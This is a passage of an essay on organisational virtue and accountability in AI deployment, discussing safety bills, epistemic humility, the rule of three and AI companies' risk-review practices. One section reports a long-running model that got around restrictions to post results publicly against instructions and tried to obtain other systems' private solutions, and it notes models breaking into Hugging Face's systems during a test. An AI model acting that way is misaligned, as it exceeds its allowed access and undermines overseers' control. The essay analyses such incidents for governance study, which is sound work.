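Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer most concerned with safety. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological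 weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies", but after safety advocates protested, it said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

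Companies may want legislation as well as delay. In September OpenAI urged congressional offices to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But a company that sincerely wants a law may still want a mild one. The objection shows that legislators should not accept a reputation for virtue in place of a statute, but it does not show that the virtue itself is worthless. A company willing to be accountable would presumably support laws that could overrule it.

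### Rules that people do not care about

The third premise is about motivation. In *Virtues Not Principles* (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2020), Ryan Khurana writes that principles fail when people either ignore them or bend them to serve what they were going to do anyway. A company might set up a review board with no power over decisions, or reduce an ethical concern to a checklist, so that staff follow the letter of a rule but miss its purpose.

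Adding penalties may not help. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) argues that ethics programmes built on simple rewards and punishments are very likely to fail, because staff focus on whatever is measured and neglect the rest, or learn to trick the programme. A fine can also turn a moral question into a commercial one. He cites a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who found that more parents collected their children late after Israeli day-care centres began fining them for it. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. A developer with billions at stake could likewise treat a modest penalty as the price of skipping a test.

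Critics can reply that virtues are in an even worse position than rules, since nobody can enforce them. A court can order a company to file a report but not to care about what is in it. The evidence for enforcement is also stronger than Hagendorff suggests. Mittelstadt describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, on whether codes of ethics change professional behaviour. It found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct unless the organisation both built it into its culture and actively enforced it. That supports the third premise, because a rule that nobody takes to heart does little, but it counts equally against relying on good character without penalties. The day-care result also depends partly on the fine being small enough to look like a price, so it is a poor guide to what happens when the penalty is losing the right to sell the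 product.

### Hagendorff's six virtues

Hagendorff derived his list of virtues from the AI ethics guidelines he criticises. He took three surveys of those guidelines, including Jobin and colleagues', and collected the recurring principles, from common ones such as fairness to rarer ones such as sustainability. For each principle, he asked whether a given virtue would lead people, without outside pressure, to act in ways likely to satisfy it. A just engineer, for instance, will try to avoid building a system that discriminates, whether or not a guideline mentions discrimination. He found that four *basic virtues* covered every principle.

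He then added two *second-order virtues*, which help people live up to the basic four. They address what psychologists call *bounded ethicality*, the ways bias and circumstance stop people from acting on their own values. For example, most people rate themselves and their own organisations as more ethical than average.

| Hagendorff's virtue | What it leads people to do | Closest of the four virtues discussed here |
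|---|---|---|
| Justice | Avoid discrimination, and use AI only where it is fair to do so | Restraint, in part |
| Honesty | Disclose data, methods and mistakes | Accountability and humility, in part |
| Responsibility | Feel answerable for results, even when blame is easy to spread around | Accountability |
| Care | Notice others' needs and prevent harm | None |
| Prudence | Recognise one's own biases and slow down | Epistemic humility |
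| Fortitude | Speak up against managers, colleagues or commercial pressure | Moral courage |

Fortitude and moral courage match closely. One of Hagendorff's examples is an employee who insists on a pilot test when managers have ordered a risky product to be released as fast as possible. Responsibility is less like accountability than it seems, because professionals can feel responsible even when nobody has the power to question them. Prudence covers only part of humility because it concerns flaws in one's own thinking, and even an unbiased developer may not know what its model will do.

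Restraint is conspicuously missing from Hagendorff's list of virtues. Khurana, who starts from the ancient cardinal virtues instead of from guidelines, includes temperance, which keeps the desire for profit, power or recognition from clouding judgement. Hagendorff probably has no such virtue because he drew his list from guidelines. These mostly tell people how to build AI well, and Mittelstadt notes that they leave the legitimacy of particular applications largely unquestioned. A list based on them is likely to neglect the same question. Hagendorff himself complains that guidelines favour issues for which technical solutions already exist, but he does not seem to notice that this could have skewed his virtues too.

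A company could be humble, accountable, brave and restrained mainly for the sake of its investors. These four virtues therefore presuppose care, meaning some concern for the people a system affects.

Hagendorff writes about practitioners, but virtuous people can still make up a careless organisation, as the ACME case showed. Some of his measures for cultivating virtue do address the organisation. He recommends that individuals learn about the virtues and practical remedies, develop a sense that their own choices matter, make public commitments, and join discussion groups where colleagues criticise one another's decisions. He recommends that organisations have leaders who set an example, a caring climate, more women on the staff, less time pressure and openness to outside criticism. Reducing time pressure fits what happened with the hurried seminary students. Some of his other evidence has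 held up less well. For instance, he says that ethical decisions use up mental energy, but large attempts to replicate the effect behind this idea have mostly failed.

Few people have tried the scheme in a workplace. *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, 2025) describes a trial at a Dutch bank that uses AI to look for fraud and terrorist financing. Seven employees, most of them data scientists, spent two and a half hours with a professional facilitator on the question "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?", working through a real dilemma from their own jobs. The researchers analysed the minutes and concluded that the participants came to understand the virtues in a more refined way, and that the method strengthens fortitude. The first conclusion is plausible, but the minutes of one meeting of volunteers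 cannot show what people do when a manager wants something different, which is the evidence the second conclusion needs.

### Duties to shareholders

Even a company with these virtues may have duties that conflict with acting on them. Mittelstadt points out that companies and their employees owe their principal fiduciary duties to shareholders, so public interests do not come first. On this view, a board that gives up a billion dollars to protect strangers is being generous with shareholders' money.

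The law gives company directors some freedom to put safety ahead of profit. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts seldom second-guess directors who decide in good faith and on proper information. Directors can usually argue that avoiding a disaster serves the company in the long run. OpenAI and Anthropic are also both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter, so they may lawfully choose safety over profit.

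A director who puts the public interest ahead of shareholders' returns may not keep her seat for long, since shareholders elect the board. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance the two, and members of the public cannot. Directors' duty to shareholders does not rule out organisational virtue, but shareholders can penalise directors who practise it. A statute requiring such conduct would help a conscientious director, because she could tell investors that the company had no choice.

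### Law alone, or law and character

In late September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which looked like the kind of conduct that advocates of virtue want. The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with scientists' comments, collected responses in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026). Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news", but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and asked for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted clear regulation, led by governments rather than AI companies. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

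Baronchelli's comparison suggests the best case for relying on law alone. People do not need to know whether a carmaker is courageous, because the law forbids it to sell cars with faulty brakes. People whom an AI system might harm have usually had no say in its release, so their safety should not depend on the company's character. Law also binds every company, including the least scrupulous, and citizens can argue about it in public and vote out the people who wrote it. On this view, it does not matter why a company complies. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "No industry gets to police itself", and that Americans' safety should never depend on a company's promise.

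This is a convincing argument for having the law, but a less convincing one that the law would be enough, because it depends on a regulator being able to specify good conduct and see whether it has occurred. This can fail even with cars. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. The company evaded the emissions limit for years, although the limit was precise and regulators did the measuring themselves. Defenders of law alone can fairly reply that better tests exposed the fraud and that heavy penalties followed.

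The regulator's task is harder with AI. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the problem. A company might do this cynically or in good faith, and an official who saw only the improved score could not tell which. Staff who care about the fault would keep looking for it in other conditions and tell the regulator what they found. The regulator may also be short of people. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one proposal for testing before release, observed that such a requirement binds companies only to the extent that CAISI, the federal body that would enforce it, has the capacity to do so. The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside the companies, which should help, but they would still depend on employees to show them where to look.

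A licensing system would still depend on character, because an official would then have to make the judgement that a release board makes now. That official would also need humility about what the tests had shown, and some courage to resist the company's lobbyists.

The bills also do not cover most deployment decisions. All three are aimed at the developers of the most advanced models, and none would determine whether a hospital should keep its emergency ranking program running through a crowded January.

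## Epistemic humility about what a system will do

A hospital deciding whether to keep using its program for ranking emergency patients during a crowded January cannot be sure how the program will behave with twice the usual number of patients. The supplier may never have tested it in those conditions. Developers face the same uncertainty about their own models, on a much larger scale. Epistemic humility requires an organisation to act differently because of such gaps in its knowledge. Several practices resemble humility but involve only admitting the gaps.

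### Owning a limitation

Philosophers have mostly studied this trait in individuals. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, define it as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Limitations include gaps in knowledge, mistakes, unreliable methods and habits such as jumping to conclusions. A person who pays proper attention to a limitation thinks of it when it matters, and not all the time. To own it, she must be disposed to do four things:

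1. Believe that she has the limitation, and that it caused whatever went wrong because of it.
2. Admit it to others when the occasion calls for it.
3. Care about it and take it seriously.
4. Feel regret or dismay about it, but not hostility when others point it out.

They describe a newly promoted dean who knows he is terrible at budgets, overspends drastically, and then blames his staff or the recession. He is aware of his limitation but does not own it. A developer would be like the dean if it knew its tests were weak on long tasks and then blamed a customer's odd instructions when one went wrong.

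An organisation can do the first three things through its records, its publications and its budget. It cannot literally feel regret, but on Baddorf and McKay's view it only needs something that serves the same function, such as a settled practice of thanking outside researchers who find faults instead of threatening to sue them. It can also own a limitation that it cannot remove. Nobody can yet predict everything that a large model will do, and a developer can own that ignorance by planning around it.

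Some critics think that defining intellectual humility as owning one's limitations leaves out how humble people treat others, since we expect them to be respectful and not domineering. Baehr, who helped develop the definition, replies in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility* (2022) that some of these qualities belong to other virtues, and that owning one's limitations is already largely a matter of how one deals with other people. His second point seems right for companies, which often learn of their limitations from outsiders.

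### Low confidence, calibration and disclaimers

Humility is different from a low opinion of oneself because, as Whitcomb and colleagues point out, someone can underrate his abilities and still have no idea what his weaknesses are. A start-up that calls itself small and inexperienced may never have asked where its product fails. A team can also know that it is among the best in the world at testing models and still take the gaps in its tests seriously.

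*Calibration* comes closer to humility. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. This skill is useful to anyone who wants to be humble, but it concerns only what a person believes. Whitcomb and colleagues imagine a man who correctly believes that his opinions on current affairs are groundless but keeps making proclamations about politics. Similarly, a company could correctly estimate a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident and still launch without preparing for one.

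Disclaimers are the easiest way to imitate humility. Many chatbots carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. This is true, but a company can print it whatever its tests have shown, and users can't learn from it which mistakes to expect or how often. An admission of ignorance is evidence of humility when a decision depends on it, for example when a hospital has a second doctor read the kind of scan on which its program is weakest.

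### Habits for the unknown

In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) describes humility as something institutions practise. She argues that governments have put great ingenuity into predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which she calls "technologies of hubris". These methods have three weaknesses. Analysts concentrate on what they can already measure and become overconfident about the rest. People who cannot put their concerns in the experts' terms struggle to be heard. And the methods work poorly for anything outside their starting assumptions. Toxicologists, for instance, kept refining their tests of single chemicals, although people usually encounter many at once.

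Her proposed *technologies of humility* would supplement these methods. They are "institutionalized habits of thought" for dealing with what is unknown, uncertain or beyond control. They centre on four questions: what a project is for, whom it might harm, who stands to gain from it, and how anyone could find this out. She thinks the public should help answer them, starting early in research and development. In a later exchange in Boston Review about pandemic policy, she argued that humility should be a collective practice and not only a personal attitude.

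An ordinary risk assessment of the hospital's ranking program would produce an error rate. Asking Jasanoff's questions might reveal that the real problem is a shortage of nurses, or that the program does worst with patients who cannot describe their symptoms in fluent English. The last question is perhaps the hardest, because if the program ranks a man too low and he gives up waiting and goes home, the hospital may never find out about the mistake.

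Jasanoff acknowledges that opening a decision to the public can harden a dispute instead of settling it, and that her four questions have "untested force". Together with the philosophers' account, her questions still suggest some fairly concrete demands. Before it decides, an organisation should write down what it does not know, because unknowns it lists only afterwards are likely to serve as excuses. It should let people outside the project, and preferably outside the organisation, try to prove it wrong. Where doubt remains, it should prefer steps it can reverse. The people who want to deploy a system should have to show that it is safe enough, so that a lack of evidence counts against them.

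### What 10,000 clean tests can show

A clean test record proves less than most people expect. Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 independent tests of a model and sees no failures. If the model fails on any one use with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely, so the developer can look for the rate at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

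(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and therefore:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model passes all 10,000 tests, the developer can rule out failure rates above 3 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, because at any higher rate the chance of at least one failure would have been over 95 per cent. The developer cannot rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if people used the model ten million times a day.

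Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, or who have not yet had a disaster of their own. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule, which assumes no prior knowledge of the failure rate, gives a best guess of about 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 failures a day. Someone who knew how similar models had performed could improve on both figures. The developer would need 30 million clean tests to bring the upper limit down to one failure a day. Whether that much testing is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does, since 3,000 wrong doses of medicine a day would matter far more than 3,000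 misspelt names.

Organisations that deploy AI usually have far less evidence. A hospital that tests its ranking program on 300 patients and finds no dangerous mistakes can rule out only error rates above 1 in 100. If it sees 200 patients a day, the program could still make two dangerous mistakes daily.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble future uses. Ten thousand rewordings of the same fifty questions may provide little more evidence than the fifty questions alone, and a trial on 300 patients in June is weak evidence of how the system will perform in January. More tests of the same kind do not help, because they only make the developer surer about conditions that differ from the real ones.

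### A model that behaved differently in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a case in which this assumption failed. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some employees limited access to the model and monitored what happened. Behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed soon appeared.

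In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post the results of an experiment only on the company's Slack. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to submit results to a public website, and the model followed those instead, getting around restrictions meant to prevent this. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve.

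OpenAI explains that evaluations designed for shorter tasks can miss such behaviour, because a model that works for days has many more chances to do something unwanted. Each step may also look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. If the model had passed ten thousand more short tests, the company would still have learned almost nothing about how it behaves on long tasks.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model was worse at retaining its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to do better. It also added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the rest to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported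 no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

OpenAI does fairly well by Whitcomb and colleagues' standard. It traced the trouble to gaps in its own evaluations, admitted this publicly and changed the evaluations. But "no serious circumvention" is another clean record, and OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions behind it, so readers cannot work out an upper limit on how often serious circumvention happens. The replays also covered only situations the company already knew about.

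OpenAI also concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", its existing policy of releasing models in stages and learning from each stage. That may be true, but it is also the lesson the company was most likely to draw. Jasanoff observes that after a disaster, people often accept only the lessons that fit their original assumptions. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the industry improved its accounting and its communication about risk, but developed no new way to judge what happens when a plant designed in one country operates in a very different one. OpenAI's July remedies mainly concerned internal use, but its models broke into Hugging Face's systems that month during a test. In August OpenAI announced that it was monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

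OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but the pause could not reverse everything because other participants had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries. The method was a harmless improvement in training small language models, but a dangerous secret would have been just as hard to take back.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it had only a few days of preliminary results and some expert assessments. It had not shown that Astra had reached the threshold, but it started to tighten security in case the model had, with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

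A developer that doesn't know whether a model is dangerous can err by treating a dangerous model as ordinary or an ordinary model as dangerous. Suppose that the first mistake would cause a loss of *L*, and that precautions would prevent that loss but cause a loss of *C*. If the chance that the model is dangerous is *p*, the expected loss without precautions is *pL*, so precautions are worth taking whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If an accident would cause a thousand times as much loss as the delay from taking precautions, they are justified once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 1,000, long before there is proof.

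OpenAI also deserves credit for committing to its framework well before any model approached these capabilities, so it did not have to invent a procedure when it was preparing a launch. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing the release of one of its own models because of cyber risks.

But the rule cannot be applied literally. As the rule of three shows, no finite number of tests can completely rule out a failure, so a developer that demanded certainty would have to treat every model as Critical. OpenAI placed earlier models at the lower High level, so it must have some standard for how much evidence is enough, but it did not state one in its announcement. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the company will accept weaker evidence for ruling out danger when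 a rival is ahead.

OpenAI also applied the rule to only one of its two questions. By September it knew that Astra had reached the Critical level, but not whether the safeguards would hold. It judged them sufficient without claiming that it could rule out failure. Sufficiency is a weaker standard, though probably the only one that any developer could meet. OpenAI's remaining doubt showed in the limits it put on access to Astra's hacking abilities, and the company promised to be open about the risks that remained.

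OpenAI also continued testing after the launch. According to notes in the system card (OpenAI, 2026), on 22 September, nineteen days after the release, it added Astra's results on new versions of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A week later it added an appendix on a product called dots, "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything", which run on Astra. Always-on agents are a new kind of use, and good results on shorter jobs don't necessarily show how they will behave. The description of dots also illustrates a difficulty that Whitcomb and colleagues discuss. On their account, someone can own his limitations and still boast about his strengths, and so be both humble and arrogant. They think that a fully rational person could not be like this, but that real people often are. The same could easily be true of a company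 with separate safety and marketing departments.

### Who is in a position to doubt

At OpenAI, the doubts about Astra reached people who could act on them. Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026), in *Sceptical by design*, argue that AI governance often fails because doubts do not reach such people. They report that three-quarters of organisations have policies on using AI, but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse. An organisation can publish principles and assign responsibilities without anyone in authority questioning a particular system. They distinguish three forms of this failure.

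People may doubt the wrong part of a system. In October 2025 France's Défenseur des Droits, an official rights watchdog, ruled that Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements discriminated by sex. The system had shown advertisements for mechanics almost exclusively to men and those for preschool teachers almost exclusively to women. Meta, which owns Facebook, had restricted how advertisers could target people, but the bias arose in its own delivery algorithm, and it took outside investigators to expose it.

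People who doubt an AI system may have no power, and those whose job is to question it, such as a safety committee, may not know that it is in use. Blasco-Arcas and Lee cite a survey in which half of American workers said that they used AI tools at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it.

The organisation may also have no review at which someone has to ask whether it must stand behind what its system tells people. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline told a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, and lost in 2024. Blasco-Arcas and Lee think the deeper fault was that Air Canada had no such review.

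The paper is an unrefereed draft, and it chose its illustrative cases after things had gone wrong. In hindsight, almost any failure looks like something that somebody should have had doubts about. The paper's practical test is more useful than its cases. A manager should be able to name one occasion in the past year when internal doubt changed a decision about deploying AI. OpenAI's pause in access to its long-running model would count. A company could pass the test with a trivial delay, and one that deployed very little might fail it without having done anything wrong, but a large company that could not name a single case should explain why.

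Blasco-Arcas and Lee also suggest that companies that publicly express doubts about their systems may win customers' trust. Even if they do, this is a poor reason for doubting. Whitcomb and colleagues imagine a greedy manager who cultivates humility because his employer rewards it. They accept that he becomes humble, but deny that his humility is an intellectual virtue, because he wants money and rank rather than knowledge. A company with the same motive would have little reason to look for faults that its customers would never notice.

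A small start-up may have nobody with time to think about the product as a whole. Innocenti (2025), in *Reflexivity and AI start-ups*, thinks that a team can still reflect on the values its work serves, in roughly the way that a swarm of bees chooses a nest. A scout bee advertises a site by dancing. The bees that follow the dance inspect the site themselves, and dance for it only if they also find it good. The swarm usually chooses well, even though no bee compares all the sites.

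In Innocenti's version, an engineer notices that the most efficient way to do her job conflicts with another of her responsibilities, perhaps as a parent or a citizen. She tells her colleagues. Each colleague considers the problem from his own point of view and, if he agrees that it matters, either finds a technical solution or passes the concern on. Drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, Innocenti sets three conditions for this to work: the members must know what they are pursuing and why, be able to stand back from the demands of their role, and recognise that they depend on one another.

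ACME, whose well-meaning staff polluted a river through a series of sensible changes, is an obvious problem for this idea because nobody there would have noticed a conflict to report. Innocenti answers that ACME had divided up its work badly, since no one's tasks included the discharges. That is fair, but somebody has to look at the whole company to see that no one is responsible for the river, and much of the idea's appeal was that the swarm would make this unnecessary. Somebody also has to look at the whole system to catch a model that misbehaves only over several days, because engineers who each check one component may have no reason for concern.

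Innocenti's argument is theoretical, but his interviews with a start-up's research team, in *Moral Hermeneutics in R&D Teams* (2025), offer some support. He suggests that teams may do better when their members discuss conflicts between their responsibilities together instead of smoothing them over. He studied only one laboratory, but his conclusion fits the example of the church committee whose open-minded members became closed-minded when they met. Members' doubts don't make an organisation humbler if they keep them to themselves.

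### Paralysis, and releasing in order to learn

Whitcomb and colleagues regard excessive attention to one's limitations as a failing, which they call servility, and they pair humility with *proper pride*, the readiness to recognise one's strengths and use them. Humility therefore need not stop an organisation from ever deploying anything, though there is always another test to run and a developer that had to wait for 30 million clean results might wait for ever. A hospital that ignores good evidence for a tool because the evidence is imperfect is being servile rather than humble. Its managers are also uncertain about what will happen without the tool, and have no reason to treat that uncertainty as harmless. The amount of evidence required should depend on how bad a failure would be and how easily the organisation could undo it. A program that drafts letters for a clerk to check needs much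 less evidence than one that sets doses.

The opposite worry is that companies will use humility as an excuse to release products early. If tests can never anticipate everything, a company can say that it has to let people use a model to find out what it will do. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it says that deployment reveals behaviour that evaluations miss, and the case of the long-running model supports it. But in that case only a limited group of OpenAI's own employees used the model, and the company monitored it and could stop it. The case is therefore good evidence for starting small, but hardly any evidence for releasing a model to the public.

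By the rule of three, if a model fails 3 times in 10,000 uses, a company that carefully monitors 10,000 ordinary uses has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. It doesn't need ten million users to find a fault that common. A much larger release reveals only rarer faults, and it exposes far more people to all of them. Most of those people never agreed to take part in an experiment. The company also earns money from a large release, which is a reason to be suspicious when it calls the release research.

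A company that sincerely wants to learn from a release can say beforehand what it hopes to find out and what result would make it stop, and choose the smallest release that would provide the answer. Even then, this method suits only failures that people can survive and repair. A company cannot wait for an attack on a hospital network to kill patients before finding out how likely such an attack was. The hospital with the ranking program has an easier choice. It can let the program rank patients silently through December while the nurses still decide who is seen first, then compare the two lists before anyone has to rely on the program in January.

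## Accountability for the decision to deploy

Suppose the hospital starts relying on its ranking program, and a man dies in the waiting room after the program puts him near the bottom of the list. His family will want to know who decided to trust the program, and why. In England, a coroner might hold an inquest, where the hospital's managers would have to give evidence and the family could question them. This would serve the family much better than a statement of regret on the hospital's website.

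### What accountability consists of

Many scholars of public administration start from the definition that Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes accountability as a relationship, which has these parts:

1. An *actor*, whose conduct is at issue. Here it is the hospital, or the executive who signed for the program.
2. A *forum*, the person or body to whom the actor must answer, such as the coroner.
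3. A duty on the actor to explain and justify its conduct.
4. The forum's ability to ask questions.
5. The forum's ability to pass judgement.
6. The possibility that the actor will face consequences.

The managers must explain what happened and why they relied on the program, and the coroner can press them if their reasons seem weak. For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely supplying information because it carries the possibility of consequences. These need not be formal. A coroner cannot fine the hospital or find it liable, but can send a report to anyone with the power to prevent similar deaths, who then has to reply. An executive may also lose her job because of bad publicity.

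*Transparency* means making information available, and it may involve no forum. In the foreword to Anthropic's 2026 *Public Benefit Report*, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". She accepts a duty to explain, but no reader of the report can make her answer a follow-up question. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or suffer a penalty. The hospital's insurer might settle with the family on condition that nobody discusses the case, which would leave the family with money but no explanation. It is also not enough for the data scientist who recommended the program to feel deeply responsible for the death, since nobody can correct her if she judges herself too kindly.

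Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. An official who can forbid the hospital to buy the program controls the decision without calling anyone to account for it, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. With AI the two are often closely connected. The hospital in effect decides each day to keep the program running, so an inquiry into last week's rankings can still change later ones.

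In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. As a virtue, it means being open, fair and responsive, which is often what people mean when they call an official accountable. As a mechanism, it is an arrangement that lets a forum, such as a court, call the official to account, whatever her character. Either can exist without the other. A chief executive may answer every question candidly, for example, although nobody could make him. Bovens warns that people disagree about what accountable behaviour involves and that its standards vary with the role and the place. It is easier to check whether a mechanism exists, so it makes sense to look for that first and then ask how the company behaves within it.

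### Many hands

The man's family may have trouble working out whom to hold accountable, even if every organisation involved tells the truth. Suppose that a developer trained a general language model, a software vendor built the ranking program on top of it, and the hospital bought the program. The hospital's managers say that the vendor had tested the product and that they could not inspect the model inside it. The vendor replies that it had instructed nurses in the manual to check every low ranking, that the hospital dropped these checks when it became crowded, and that the developer had updated the model in November. The developer says that its terms forbid medical use without professional review, and that it had never heard of this hospital.

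The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to respond:

- It can treat the organisation as a single actor, which saves working out who did what, but lets individuals hide behind it.
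- It can hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below, though she may honestly not have known.
- It can hold every member responsible for the whole, which is usually unfair to most of them.
- It can judge each person by his or her own contribution. This is the fairest method, but an outsider may find it almost impossible to reconstruct the contributions.

None of these quite fits a chain of three organisations, though the forum could reasonably begin with the hospital. The hospital chose to expose its patients to the program, and the family knows how to reach it. But it can answer properly only if its contract gives it the right to see the vendor's test results and a record of every change to the model, and requires the vendor to help with an inquiry. If its managers signed without these terms, they agreed to answer for a program they could not explain. Naming one executive before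 launch to answer for the program would also help, provided she has the authority to switch it off.

Computers add further difficulties. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, observed that people readily blame the machine, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Air Canada blamed the machine when it told the tribunal that its chatbot was a separate entity. A program cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense because it has nothing to lose, so an organisation that presents it as one is proposing that nobody be held accountable.

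### Boards, legislators and the public

A company's board has strong formal powers to hold the chief executive to account. It can question him in private, see confidential material and dismiss him. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff then threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were losing their seats. A board can impose consequences only if the company would survive them and enough employees and investors will accept them. It also depends on the executives for much of its information.

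Legislators are further away but harder for a company to ignore. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, demanded information from Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions the company had failed to answer fully, including whether the three incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones, whether anyone had warned it of the risk beforehand, and how close one model had come to obtaining funds. Casar could ask questions and criticise the replies, but a single member cannot compel a company to answer, which usually takes a committee with subpoena power.

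The public can judge a company freely, but it can seldom demand an explanation, and it acts only through many separate choices about what to buy, where to work and how to vote. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, joined scientists and legal scholars in a statement against Anthropic's safety branding, announced as *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading the next day and rose 17 per cent, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors may have disagreed with the statement or may not have cared, but either way the company faced no obvious consequence.

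### Who reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports

An outside reviewer might have expertise that the public lacks and, unlike executives, be independent. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, is a serious attempt to set up this kind of review. It also dropped an earlier promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic said when announcing this version that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

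Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* on its released models and on any internal ones that pose significant further risks. The report must set out how a catastrophe could happen, the evidence about each model, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision. The Trust is meant to hold the company to its mission, and Anthropic says the trustees own no shares in the company. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the danger unavoidable.

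The policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. In April Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request a review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Reviewers must be experts with no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there, and they should not depend on AI companies for their living. Anthropic may withhold information from them only when the law requires it or to protect its legal rights. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and they may criticise the company's conduct as long as they don't disclose its confidential information.

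These terms include most of the elements of accountability that Bovens lists. Anthropic has to explain itself to competent reviewers, who can ask questions and publish a judgement. But the policy attaches no consequence to a bad review. A harsh one would embarrass the company and might alarm its staff, many of whom can read the full report, though it wouldn't oblige anyone to reconsider a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision, and they may have approved the report before the reviewers finish.

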